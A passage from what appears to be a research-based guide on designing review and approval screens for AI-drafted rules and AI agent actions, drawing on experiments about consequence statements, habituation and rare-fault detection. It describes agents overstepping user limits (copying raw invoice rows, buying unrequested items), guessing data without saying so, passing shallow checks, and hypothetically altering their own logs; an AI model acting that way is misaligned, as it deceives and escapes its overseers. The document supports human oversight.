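Drafters already have customs that make comparison possible. Georgia Municipal Association's *City Clerk Handbook* advises that an amendment should refer to the ordinance it changes, and recommends above all that the city attorney review an ordinance before the council approves it. Putting the two texts next to each other goes a step further. Suppose the housing office already has a rule on missed appointments:

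| Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| An applicant who misses two appointments **without good reason** moves to the end of the list. | An applicant who misses two appointments **loses their place on** the list. |

Someone who reads only the right-hand column can't see that the new rule drops the exception for people with a good reason. An applicant who was in hospital on both days would keep their place under the current rule but lose it under the new one.

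The two columns can still fail to show a change made elsewhere. If another clause now defines "appointment" to include phone calls, this sentence covers more people even though its wording is the same. A display should include every clause that uses a term whose definition has changed. A new law, such as Kingsland's data center ordinance, may have no old text to compare. It would have been useful to compare Kingsland's draft with the county proposal that ChatGPT adapted and with the parts of the city's zoning code that the draft relied on.

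To show who is affected, the office could use natural frequencies. If 300 of the 4,000 applicants would lose their places and 110 of those 300 are disabled, the reviewer also needs to know how many applicants are disabled. If 600 are, the rule would take places from 110 of the 600 disabled applicants (18%) and 190 of the 3,400 others (6%). This difference isn't visible in the total of 300. Whether the difference is acceptable still depends on the official's standard of fairness.

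Estimates need a range as well as a size. Suppose a small pilot suggests that version B leads between 3% and 27% of applicants to start attending. Its yearly cost per person could then be from $56 to $500, a range that includes version A's $350. Giving only the single figure of $100 makes B's advantage look much more certain than the pilot can justify.

Reviewers also need to know where an estimate came from. Toma and Bell cite research in which policymakers gave more weight to whether a result would apply elsewhere than to whether the original study was sound. A label such as "estimated by the model without local data" or "measured in a trial with 400 applicants" should therefore appear next to the number, not in an appendix.

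Whoever chooses the alternatives can influence the comparison. A model could put its proposal next to a much worse version, and a reviewer might pick the better of two bad rules. Toma and Bell's results are slightly reassuring, because participants did not value the strongest programmes much more when they appeared next to weaker ones. But those participants priced each programme rather than choosing between them. In *What policymakers want* (2026), participants faced something closer to a real choice, saying which of two programmes, if any, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use. A review screen should likewise include a column for no change, with its own costs and effects. For the housing office, that column would show how many appointments people miss now and how many applicants keep their places despite missing two.

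Marks on unsupported claims could have helped with the Kingsland ordinance. A program that compared every zone in the draft with the zoning code could have put "not in the city code" next to "heavy industrial". Marks should be specific and fairly rare, since putting the word "Verify" on every instruction made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Reviewers may also assume that unmarked text is correct. A screen can reduce that risk by stating what the program checked, for example "zones and section numbers checked; fees and legal procedure not checked". Council members who saw that line would at least have known that nobody had yet checked whether the law required a hearing.

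## What to show when an AI agent asks permission to act

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to decide within seconds whether it can send a file or run a command, while an official can take weeks over a draft rule. The agent's request is usually short, but even a careful reader can approve a faulty one, because the fault may lie in something the agent did several steps earlier.

### Why a harmless-looking step can be faulty

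In the invoice example from the first section, the agent asks to send report.csv to an approved auditor. The user allowed only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file, and the request does not show this. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

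The request would have read the same if report.csv had contained only totals. Reviewers can't tell identical prompts apart, however carefully they read, so their sensitivity (d′) for this pair of cases is zero. Making them more suspicious would only lead them to refuse both.

Computer commands raise the same problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to run "make clean && make", a routine command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. The command's effects depend on code stored elsewhere. The experiment, which used language models as approvers instead of people, paired dangerous tasks with safe ones that had the same request and command. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both the dangerous commands and the safe ones. Predictions of each command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocking. Running the command once in an isolated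 copy and showing the approver the observed effects reduced both. Although the experiment tested only models, a person could not distinguish identical requests and commands by their text either.

Uninformative prompts also contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 31 of them, the approval prompt had shown a command instead of its effect on the files. One prompt showed "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

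### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much more a prompt should show. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, assigned each person one of four screens, and asked each for 12 decisions, or 960 in all. Half of the requests were faulty. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

- **Short description:** a brief account of the next action.
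- **Exact arguments:** the same, plus the details the agent would pass to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Restriction and log:** the same, plus the user's original instructions and a full list of events in time order.
- **Stated consequence:** the same facts as the previous screen, arranged around a statement of what the action would bring about.

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Restriction and log | Stated consequence |
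|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Correct approvals | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
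| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

The d′ and c values here come from applying the first section's formulas to the counts from Hossain and colleagues, who did not calculate either measure. The values are approximate because they pool the 20 people who used each screen.

People who saw fuller screens were better at telling faulty requests from sound ones than people who saw the short description, and they were also more inclined to reject requests in general. If that inclination had been the only difference, the drop in approvals of sound requests to 85.8% would have come with a drop in approvals of faulty ones from 55% to about 43%. Approvals of faulty requests actually fell to 24%, and the additional drop reflects better discrimination.

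If reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would prevent about 6 false approvals and add about 57 needless refusals among 1,000 requests of which 20 are faulty. The change is worthwhile if one false approval does more harm than about nine needless refusals.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The third screen added both the restriction and the log, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The restriction probably mattered a good deal, because people can't enforce a limit they don't know about. A user who wrote the restriction an hour earlier may need the reminder less.

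Only the last step compares screens with matched evidence. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the stated consequence reduced false approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may have been no effect. They estimate that correct approvals fell by 1.7 points, with a range from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher. With 20 people per screen, the experiment was too small to settle whether the arrangement helped. The researchers also had not registered their analyses in advance.

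The time saving is a little clearer, at about 5 seconds per decision (from 0.1 to 11.0). People reported almost the same workload on the two fullest screens, and a much higher workload on both than with the short description. Stating the consequence seems to have saved people some of the work of connecting events, but they still had to read the evidence.

### What a consequence statement needs

The design behind the fourth screen follows four principles.

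| Principle | On the invoice screen |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The restriction to summary totals, in the user's own words |
| Show the exact action | The tool, the file and the recipient, taken from a record of what the agent did instead of the agent's own description |
| State the combined consequence | The agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor |
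| Make every claim checkable | Links to the steps where the agent selected the rows and wrote the file, with any gaps in the record shown as gaps |

The second principle also requires the software to check again if the details change after the reviewer approves them. Otherwise the reviewer could approve one file and the agent could send another.

The reviewer has to compare "raw invoice rows" with "summary totals only" to conclude that the action is a violation, because the consequence statement includes no verdict. Leaving the verdict out made the comparison with the log fairer, since it would have been an extra fact. The screen still highlighted the steps that mattered, out of as many as 12. Choosing them takes judgment, and in the experiment the choice was always right.

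The statement seemed most useful for long tasks. In the 12-step cases, people approved 13 of 60 faulty requests with the statement and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the fault depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or step-by-step derivation may work better. *Foresee* (2026), which tested AI-generated previews of a procedure's outcome, likewise found that people wanted the outcome they saw linked to the action they could change now.

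Nobody has yet tested what reviewers do when a consequence statement is confident and wrong. Suppose the software misses the copied rows and the screen shows report.csv as containing totals. Reviewers might then approve the request as often as people using this screen approved sound ones, which was 86% of the time. If so, the screen would lose its advantage over the plain log once the statement was wrong for about 13.5% of faulty requests.

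Hossain and colleagues' own monitoring software came close to that figure in a separate evaluation without participants, where it missed 7 of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for another 6 (10.8% in total). When its record of events was incomplete, it failed to detect 29 of 80 cumulative violations (36%). An "unknown" is less dangerous than a missed violation if the screen displays it, because the reviewer can see that something is missing. Links to the evidence may help reviewers catch missed violations if they open them. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' experiment, such links helped people catch errors in summaries of medical notes.

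### Faster checking, the same missed errors

The closest evidence on misleading statements comes from research on people checking an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and produces a trace, a running record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

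In the third study, each person judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They saw the original trace for four answers and a redesigned trace for the other four. The redesigned trace listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the relevant step and screenshot.

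| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts of accepted and rejected answers can be calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

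- Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94).
- People who caught an error did so faster (g = −0.65, from −1.54 to 0.12).
- People who missed an error were more confident in their answer (g = 0.85, from 0.01 to 1.88).

All three intervals are wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero, by very little. Still, there is no sign that the redesign reduced false approvals, and it may have made confidence less informative. People who saw the original trace were noticeably more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones, while people who saw the redesign were about equally confident in both. An organisation that sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would therefore have caught fewer mistakes with the redesign.

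The green check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green check mark. One participant said the mark made the system look completely confident. The researchers did not test the marks separately from the other changes, so their effect is uncertain. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the two screens.

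Hossain and colleagues' screen avoids one source of this problem by relying on recorded actions instead of the agent's account. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a participant believed the log's account that the agent had put three items in a restaurant order, but the browser showed only two.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

Another task in that first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. A sensible plan is to find both prices, multiply the daily price by the number of visits and subtract the price of the passes. People working with the agent completed the task 12 times and got it wrong ten times. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

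The agent's plan is the same whether it finds the price or makes it up, so a sensible plan doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the answer is correct. A confidence score that is 95% for every answer is uninformative for the same reason.

In the second study, participants still relied on the agent's process when they judged its finished answers. They used one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a cited text explaining the answer and how the agent had reached it, or a specification listing requirements and assumptions. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

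| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the process. They did best with the specification, perhaps because it could show that the agent had failed to find something. But each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People using the specification also took longer and went back to the full trace more often, and some found it confusing to see the requirements without how the agent had worked. Leaving out the process entirely is therefore unlikely to be the solution.

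Professionals take the same shortcut. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. For the aquarium task, a line such as "youth price not found; estimated at $20" would be more useful than a neat diagram of the plan, because it would appear only when the agent had guessed.

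### Errors that nothing points to

Other experiments with redesigned traces look more encouraging. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done. They got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question with a diagram that marked failed actions in red, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 93% of such questions correctly with a new interface and 80% with an existing dashboard.

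These experiments measured whether people could find information they were asked to find. People who are asked where an error occurred already know there is one, but someone deciding whether to approve an action has to suspect an error first. Marking failed commands in red doesn't help if the agent ran every command successfully on the wrong data.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks shown on the screen. Participants had read beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden fault in only 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. In the second round, after seeing how their first solutions had actually performed, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks.

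Many participants who missed a fault had done some checking, but they either misread the evidence or ran generic tests that could not reveal the fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden fault and missed another, these ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the task they got right. They gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the fault may have made them feel more thorough. An approval screen could include "What did you check?" as well as "How sure are you?", though the study did not test whether asking this improves decisions.

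A "passed" label, like the marks on the Kingsland ordinance, should state its limits where the reviewer sees it, for example "runs on the sample data; refunds not tested". The general notice Dissanayake and colleagues gave at the start was evidently not enough.

### Actions the user did not ask for

A permission prompt can describe an action clearly without saying whether anyone requested it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied this problem with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

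Yan compared three methods of handling permission, two of which resemble current products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year and found that the agents tended either to ask users very often or to let a language model review actions with little explanation. In Yan's third method, people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

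| | Person decides every action | Model passes some actions, person decides the rest | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

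The 66.8% figure is hard to compare with the others because it leaves out actions that people had already allowed or forbidden. The share of actions that went ahead covers every action, and on that measure the group with rules did an estimated 20 points worse (from 8 to 32 points) than the group that decided everything. Yan's study can't show why, because the arrangements differed in several ways at once. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

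People seem to have judged actions more by whether they were useful than by whether they had requested them. Among those who made every decision, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass. A real traveller might welcome the call, so counting it as a fault depends on the standard Yan chose. If the call is excluded, this group's false approval rate falls to 32%.

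A permission prompt could show the user's original request, "book a ride to the airport", directly above the agent's proposed action, "buy a $25 lounge pass". This applies Hossain and colleagues' first principle to a much simpler case. Yan gave every group the same descriptions of the actions, so the experiment can't show how much a reminder of the original request would help.

The prompt could also state whether the user can reverse the action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which used interviews and a survey, software practitioners said they cared about being able to reverse actions and to work out afterwards what had happened. Statements such as "You can restore this file for 30 days" or "You cannot recall this message" help a reviewer judge how much harm a mistaken approval could cause, and so how much suspicion should justify refusing, although they don't help the reviewer detect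 a fault.

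## How repeated prompts and rare errors reduce detection

People who supervise an AI agent may see dozens of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. Repetition can make them pay less attention to each prompt, which psychologists call habituation. People can also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

Habituation depends on how many similar prompts a reviewer has already seen, while the low-prevalence effect depends on what proportion of them are faulty. If an organisation removes half of its prompts at random, reviewers see less repetition, but about the same proportion of prompts are faulty. Unlike base-rate neglect, the low-prevalence effect arises because people learn from experience that faults are rare and act on that knowledge.

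### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures loosely modelled on baggage X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that people missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found much the same when ten people looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. The table gives the error rates they reported, with d′ and c calculated from those rates using the first section's formulas.

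| Share of pictures with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools missed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.37 |

People were equally good at telling pictures with tools from pictures without them whether tools were rare or common, but they needed more evidence to report a tool when tools were rare. The values are rough because they pool ten people and the lowest false alarm rate comes from about six errors.

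*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger body of research, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while the difference in discrimination was 0.13 and could be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results were never published and that 1.8 is too high.

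A higher criterion is sometimes appropriate. When the share of faulty proposals falls from 50% to 2%, a reviewer needs evidence 49 times as strong to be equally confident that a proposal is faulty. A reviewer who considers missed faults and needless refusals equally bad should therefore reject less readily. The higher criterion does harm when a missed fault is far worse than a needless refusal, as in cancer screening.

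Experts make the same adjustment. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) describes radiologists who read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. When the researchers spread the same cases over many months of a hospital's normal work, where cancer was rare, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice as many as before.

People are more likely to miss a target when its particular type is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. In a game where players searched for 78 illegal items, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). A reviewer who regularly catches payments to the wrong recipient could still miss an agent altering its own log if that happens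 much more rarely.

These results may not apply to every kind of review. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified ambiguous cases one at a time, without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened their definition of it to include milder cases, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. An official who checks draft rules for unfairness and seldom sees a clearly unfair one might start objecting to trivial differences. By contrast, looking for a forbidden recipient in a list of requests is closer to a visual search.

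Inattention may also explain part of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and regularly asked them whether their minds had wandered. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. If inattention is part of the cause, rare faults and repeated prompts both lead to errors partly by making the work dull, and reducing boredom might help with both.

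### Repeated warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation outside the laboratory. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students had to install and rank three phone apps. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a design that kept changing, sometimes with an animation.

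At the start, both groups of students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw warnings with a fixed design refused 55%, and those who saw warnings with a changing design refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The average student saw 71 warnings, so these small reductions added up.

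Rarity can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings were for risky apps. Habituation is the most likely cause, but students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. The analysis covered only risky apps, so it doesn't show whether the students became worse at telling risky apps from safe ones or more willing to install any app.

Brain scans and eye tracking in a separate experiment support the habituation account. People's attention to warnings fell over a five-day week and recovered only partly between days. Vance and colleagues also cite work by Bravo-Lillo and others in which showing people a message more often reduced the share who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

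Habituation can affect how people respond to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings. In an earlier paper of the same name, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) used an online experiment and attributed this carry-over to the similar appearance of the messages rather than to fatigue. Someone who dismisses update reminders all day may therefore pay little attention to the first permission prompt an agent shows them.

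### What Anthropic measured

Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

A research vendor also hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then replaced most permission prompts by default with an automated check, which had blocked 89% of the same commands.

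The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how well users reviewed requests. If 3% of requests were faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random. Users' settings are better evidence that many of them find the prompts a burden. About half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of those users may have had good reason to think the commands were safe, though.

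The 13.6% figure is better evidence of poor review, because the testers clearly should have rejected the command. With so many testers, chance would move the figure by only about two points either way. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command wiped a test environment. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to keep the work moving.

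Anthropic was defending a product change, and poor results for human reviewers strengthened its case. Its announcement doesn't include the dangerous commands or the rate at which testers refused ordinary ones, so readers can't calculate d′, a measure of how well the testers told the two apart. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, as real users did, their d′ would be about 0.8 overall and 0.2 after 50 prompts. At 0.2, they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

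The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers rather than individual testers becoming less careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose that half of the testers are careful, catch 22% of dangerous commands and see 30 prompts in a session. The other half click quickly, catch 5% and see 80 prompts. If the command appears at a random point in each session, testers would catch 17% of those that appear within the first 30 prompts, 5% of those that appear after 50, and 13.5% overall. These figures nearly match Anthropic's, even though each tester's detection rate stays constant in the example.

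By the later prompts, testers may also have been tired from a long session, or have come to trust an agent that had made no mistakes so far. Vance and colleagues' experiment, which followed the same people for three weeks, makes some real decline plausible. But Anthropic's figures can't show how much of the fall comes from the number of prompts.

The comparison with plans is even harder to interpret, because a user may reject a plan that has no faults. They may prefer another approach, want a smaller change or have just thought of something to add. A permission prompt usually concerns one step of work that the user has already requested, so there is less to disagree with. The 39% figure shows that people do not approve everything an agent proposes, but not that they catch more faults in plans.

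### Fewer prompts and larger decisions

An organisation could reserve prompts for actions that are irreversible or would do serious harm. If it selects them well, this addresses both the repetition and the rarity of errors. With the checker from the earlier sections, a reviewer who sees only flagged proposals reviews 67 instead of 1,000, and 27% of those are faulty instead of 2%.

But the checker misses 2 of the 20 faulty proposals, which would go ahead without review. Selective prompting therefore catches more faults only if reviewers improve enough to make up for those misses. Someone who caught 13.6% of faults when reviewing everything would have to catch more than 15.1% of the flagged ones. That improvement seems easy to achieve, given how strongly rarity affects the criterion, but part of it would come from rejecting proposals more readily, so reviewers would also reject more sound ones.

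There is little direct evidence for selective prompting with agents. Yan found no benefit from letting a model approve some of the actions, but the experiment had only 18 actions, so people had little time to get used to the prompts.

Some prompts become unnecessary if the agent can't perform the dangerous action. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that can read invoices but can't send email doesn't need to ask permission to send report.csv.

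Combining actions into larger decisions also reduces the number of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. Reviewers could then see how one action relates to another. Faulty batches would also be common. If 2% of actions are faulty and faults occur independently, a batch of 20 actions has a 33% chance of containing at least one faulty action.

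Reviewing work in batches can also cause people to miss errors. Wolfe describes "satisfaction of search", in which people who find one target in an image become less likely to report a second. A reviewer who corrects a wrong recipient might likewise overlook the raw invoice rows in the attachment. Reviewing finished work also comes too late for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending a message.

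A reviewer can approve a plan before the agent takes any of these actions, but that approval doesn't cover what the agent does later. Reviewing plans could replace prompts for routine steps, as long as the agent still has to ask before it departs from the plan or does something irreversible.

### Warnings that look different

Changing the warning's design slowed the decline among the students in Vance and colleagues' study but didn't stop it, and a new colour or animation adds no information about the request. Three weeks is also short compared with the months or years someone might spend supervising agents.

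*The Fog of Warnings* supports a related design, in which important warnings look different from routine notifications or require a different kind of response. For example, a user might click once to approve a routine edit but have to type the recipient's name before the agent sends a file outside the company. This design works only if the software correctly identifies important requests. If it presents a dangerous command in the routine style, reviewers may take the style as a sign that the command is safe.

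### Planted faults

Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. When screeners spot one, the software immediately notifies them that it was a test. Its main purposes are to train screeners and monitor their performance, but the fake weapons might also make screeners better at finding real ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with letters in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 32 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and 20% of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding displays with planted targets, followed by feedback, raised the overall share of displays with a target to 40%. People then found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, compared with 68.0% without the added displays, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

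Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets improved the search itself. Eye tracking supports this, because people looked first at letters resembling the most frequently planted target. The false alarm rate is weaker evidence, because if people had only become more willing to report a target, it would have risen from 0.5% to just 0.9%, a change that so small an experiment could easily miss.

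The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, planting targets did not improve detection of a target that was never planted. Planting payments to forbidden recipients may therefore not help reviewers notice a file with a harmless name and forbidden contents. An organisation can plant only the faults it has thought of, and a new model may introduce different ones.

The method also adds a lot of work. Becker and colleagues planted one target for every three ordinary displays. At that rate, 1,000 real proposals would need 333 planted ones, and a gain of 7.6 percentage points would mean catching about 1.5 more of the 20 real faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better for detecting cancer than having two people screen each image. Adding a second reviewer may sometimes be a better use of time, although Becker and colleagues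 note that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

An organisation can still plant a small number of faults to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose using the faults a reviewer misses to decide when that person needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate performance.

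### Feedback

Telling reviewers after every decision whether they were right can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people received feedback after every trial than when they received none. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In Esponda and colleagues' taxicab experiment, the same sort of information helped people estimate probabilities more accurately. Reviewers who know the true base rate may therefore estimate probabilities better but miss more faults.

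*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the benefit probably came from people becoming more willing to say a target was present. An organisation could copy this method by giving reviewers a short practice set of faulty and sound proposals before a long shift.

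Researchers have also lowered people's criterion by exaggerating how many targets they had missed. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists false feedback as one of two successful methods. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback made people report cancer too readily. Deceiving employees about their performance would also be hard to justify, and those who discovered it might stop believing accurate feedback.

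### Breaks, rotation and second chances

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving reviewers between tasks, but did not test these measures. The best evidence for breaks comes from a study by Vance and colleagues, in which students' odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings. That estimate is imprecise, and the recovery did not prevent the decline over three weeks. Rotating reviewers could help by giving each person fewer prompts, though a new reviewer may not know what the agent did earlier or what the user asked for.

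Breaks alone will not stop people from missing rare faults. Fleck and Mitroff's software prompted people to rest after every 200 pictures, and the researchers had warned them not to answer "absent" automatically, but they still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

Letting people correct their last answer worked much better. Ten other people in the same experiment could press a key to reverse their previous decision. They missed 10% of the rarest tools, instead of the 27% they would have missed without corrections. Nearly all the corrections were of missed tools, so they had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key.

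Such slips are probably common when someone makes hundreds of decisions and spends only a few seconds on each. They are less likely to explain errors by radiologists, who spend much longer on each image. A correction key also can't help a reviewer who never noticed the fault. For fast approvals, an agent could wait ten seconds before sending a file or running a command, and show a "cancel" button while it waits.

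## How to test whether a presentation improves accuracy

An organisation can test whether a change to an approval screen, such as a cancel button, improves reviewers' decisions. It can give some reviewers the old screen and others the new one, then compare how many faulty and sound proposals each group approves. Several of the experiments on approval screens had too few reviewers to show whether the change helped, and even a large experiment can mislead if its conditions differ too much from ordinary work.

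### Setting up the comparison

Researchers need to decide which proposals are faulty, and write down why, before any reviewer sees them. Otherwise they may be tempted to reclassify a proposal after learning that reviewers approved it with the presentation the researchers favored. When the proposals are draft rules, researchers should leave contested ones out of the accuracy figures.

Faulty and sound proposals should come in matched pairs. In one version of the invoice case, report.csv contains raw rows, and in the other it contains only totals, while the task, recipient and file name stay the same. Without matching, reviewers could score well just by noticing that requests with attachments are usually faulty. Each reviewer should see only one version, because seeing both would reveal the difference. Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 such pairs to evaluate their monitoring software and kept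 24 of them out of its development. Screen designers should also set aside cases for testing, because a screen refined on the test cases will look better than it is.

Reviewers should be assigned to screens at random, but excluding some of them afterward can undo the benefit. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), researchers recruited 551 people to get at least 85 usable participants in each of four groups. They had to exclude especially many people from the group without AI support, and after the first 400 people they stopped assigning everyone at random so they could fill the groups that were short. The people who remained in the unsupported group may have been more careful than those in the other groups. Researchers should report the exclusions for each screen and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

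To test only how evidence is arranged, both screens must contain the same facts. One way to check is to ask whether someone who used all the information perfectly would decide equally well with either screen. If not, the experiment is partly testing the effect of extra information.

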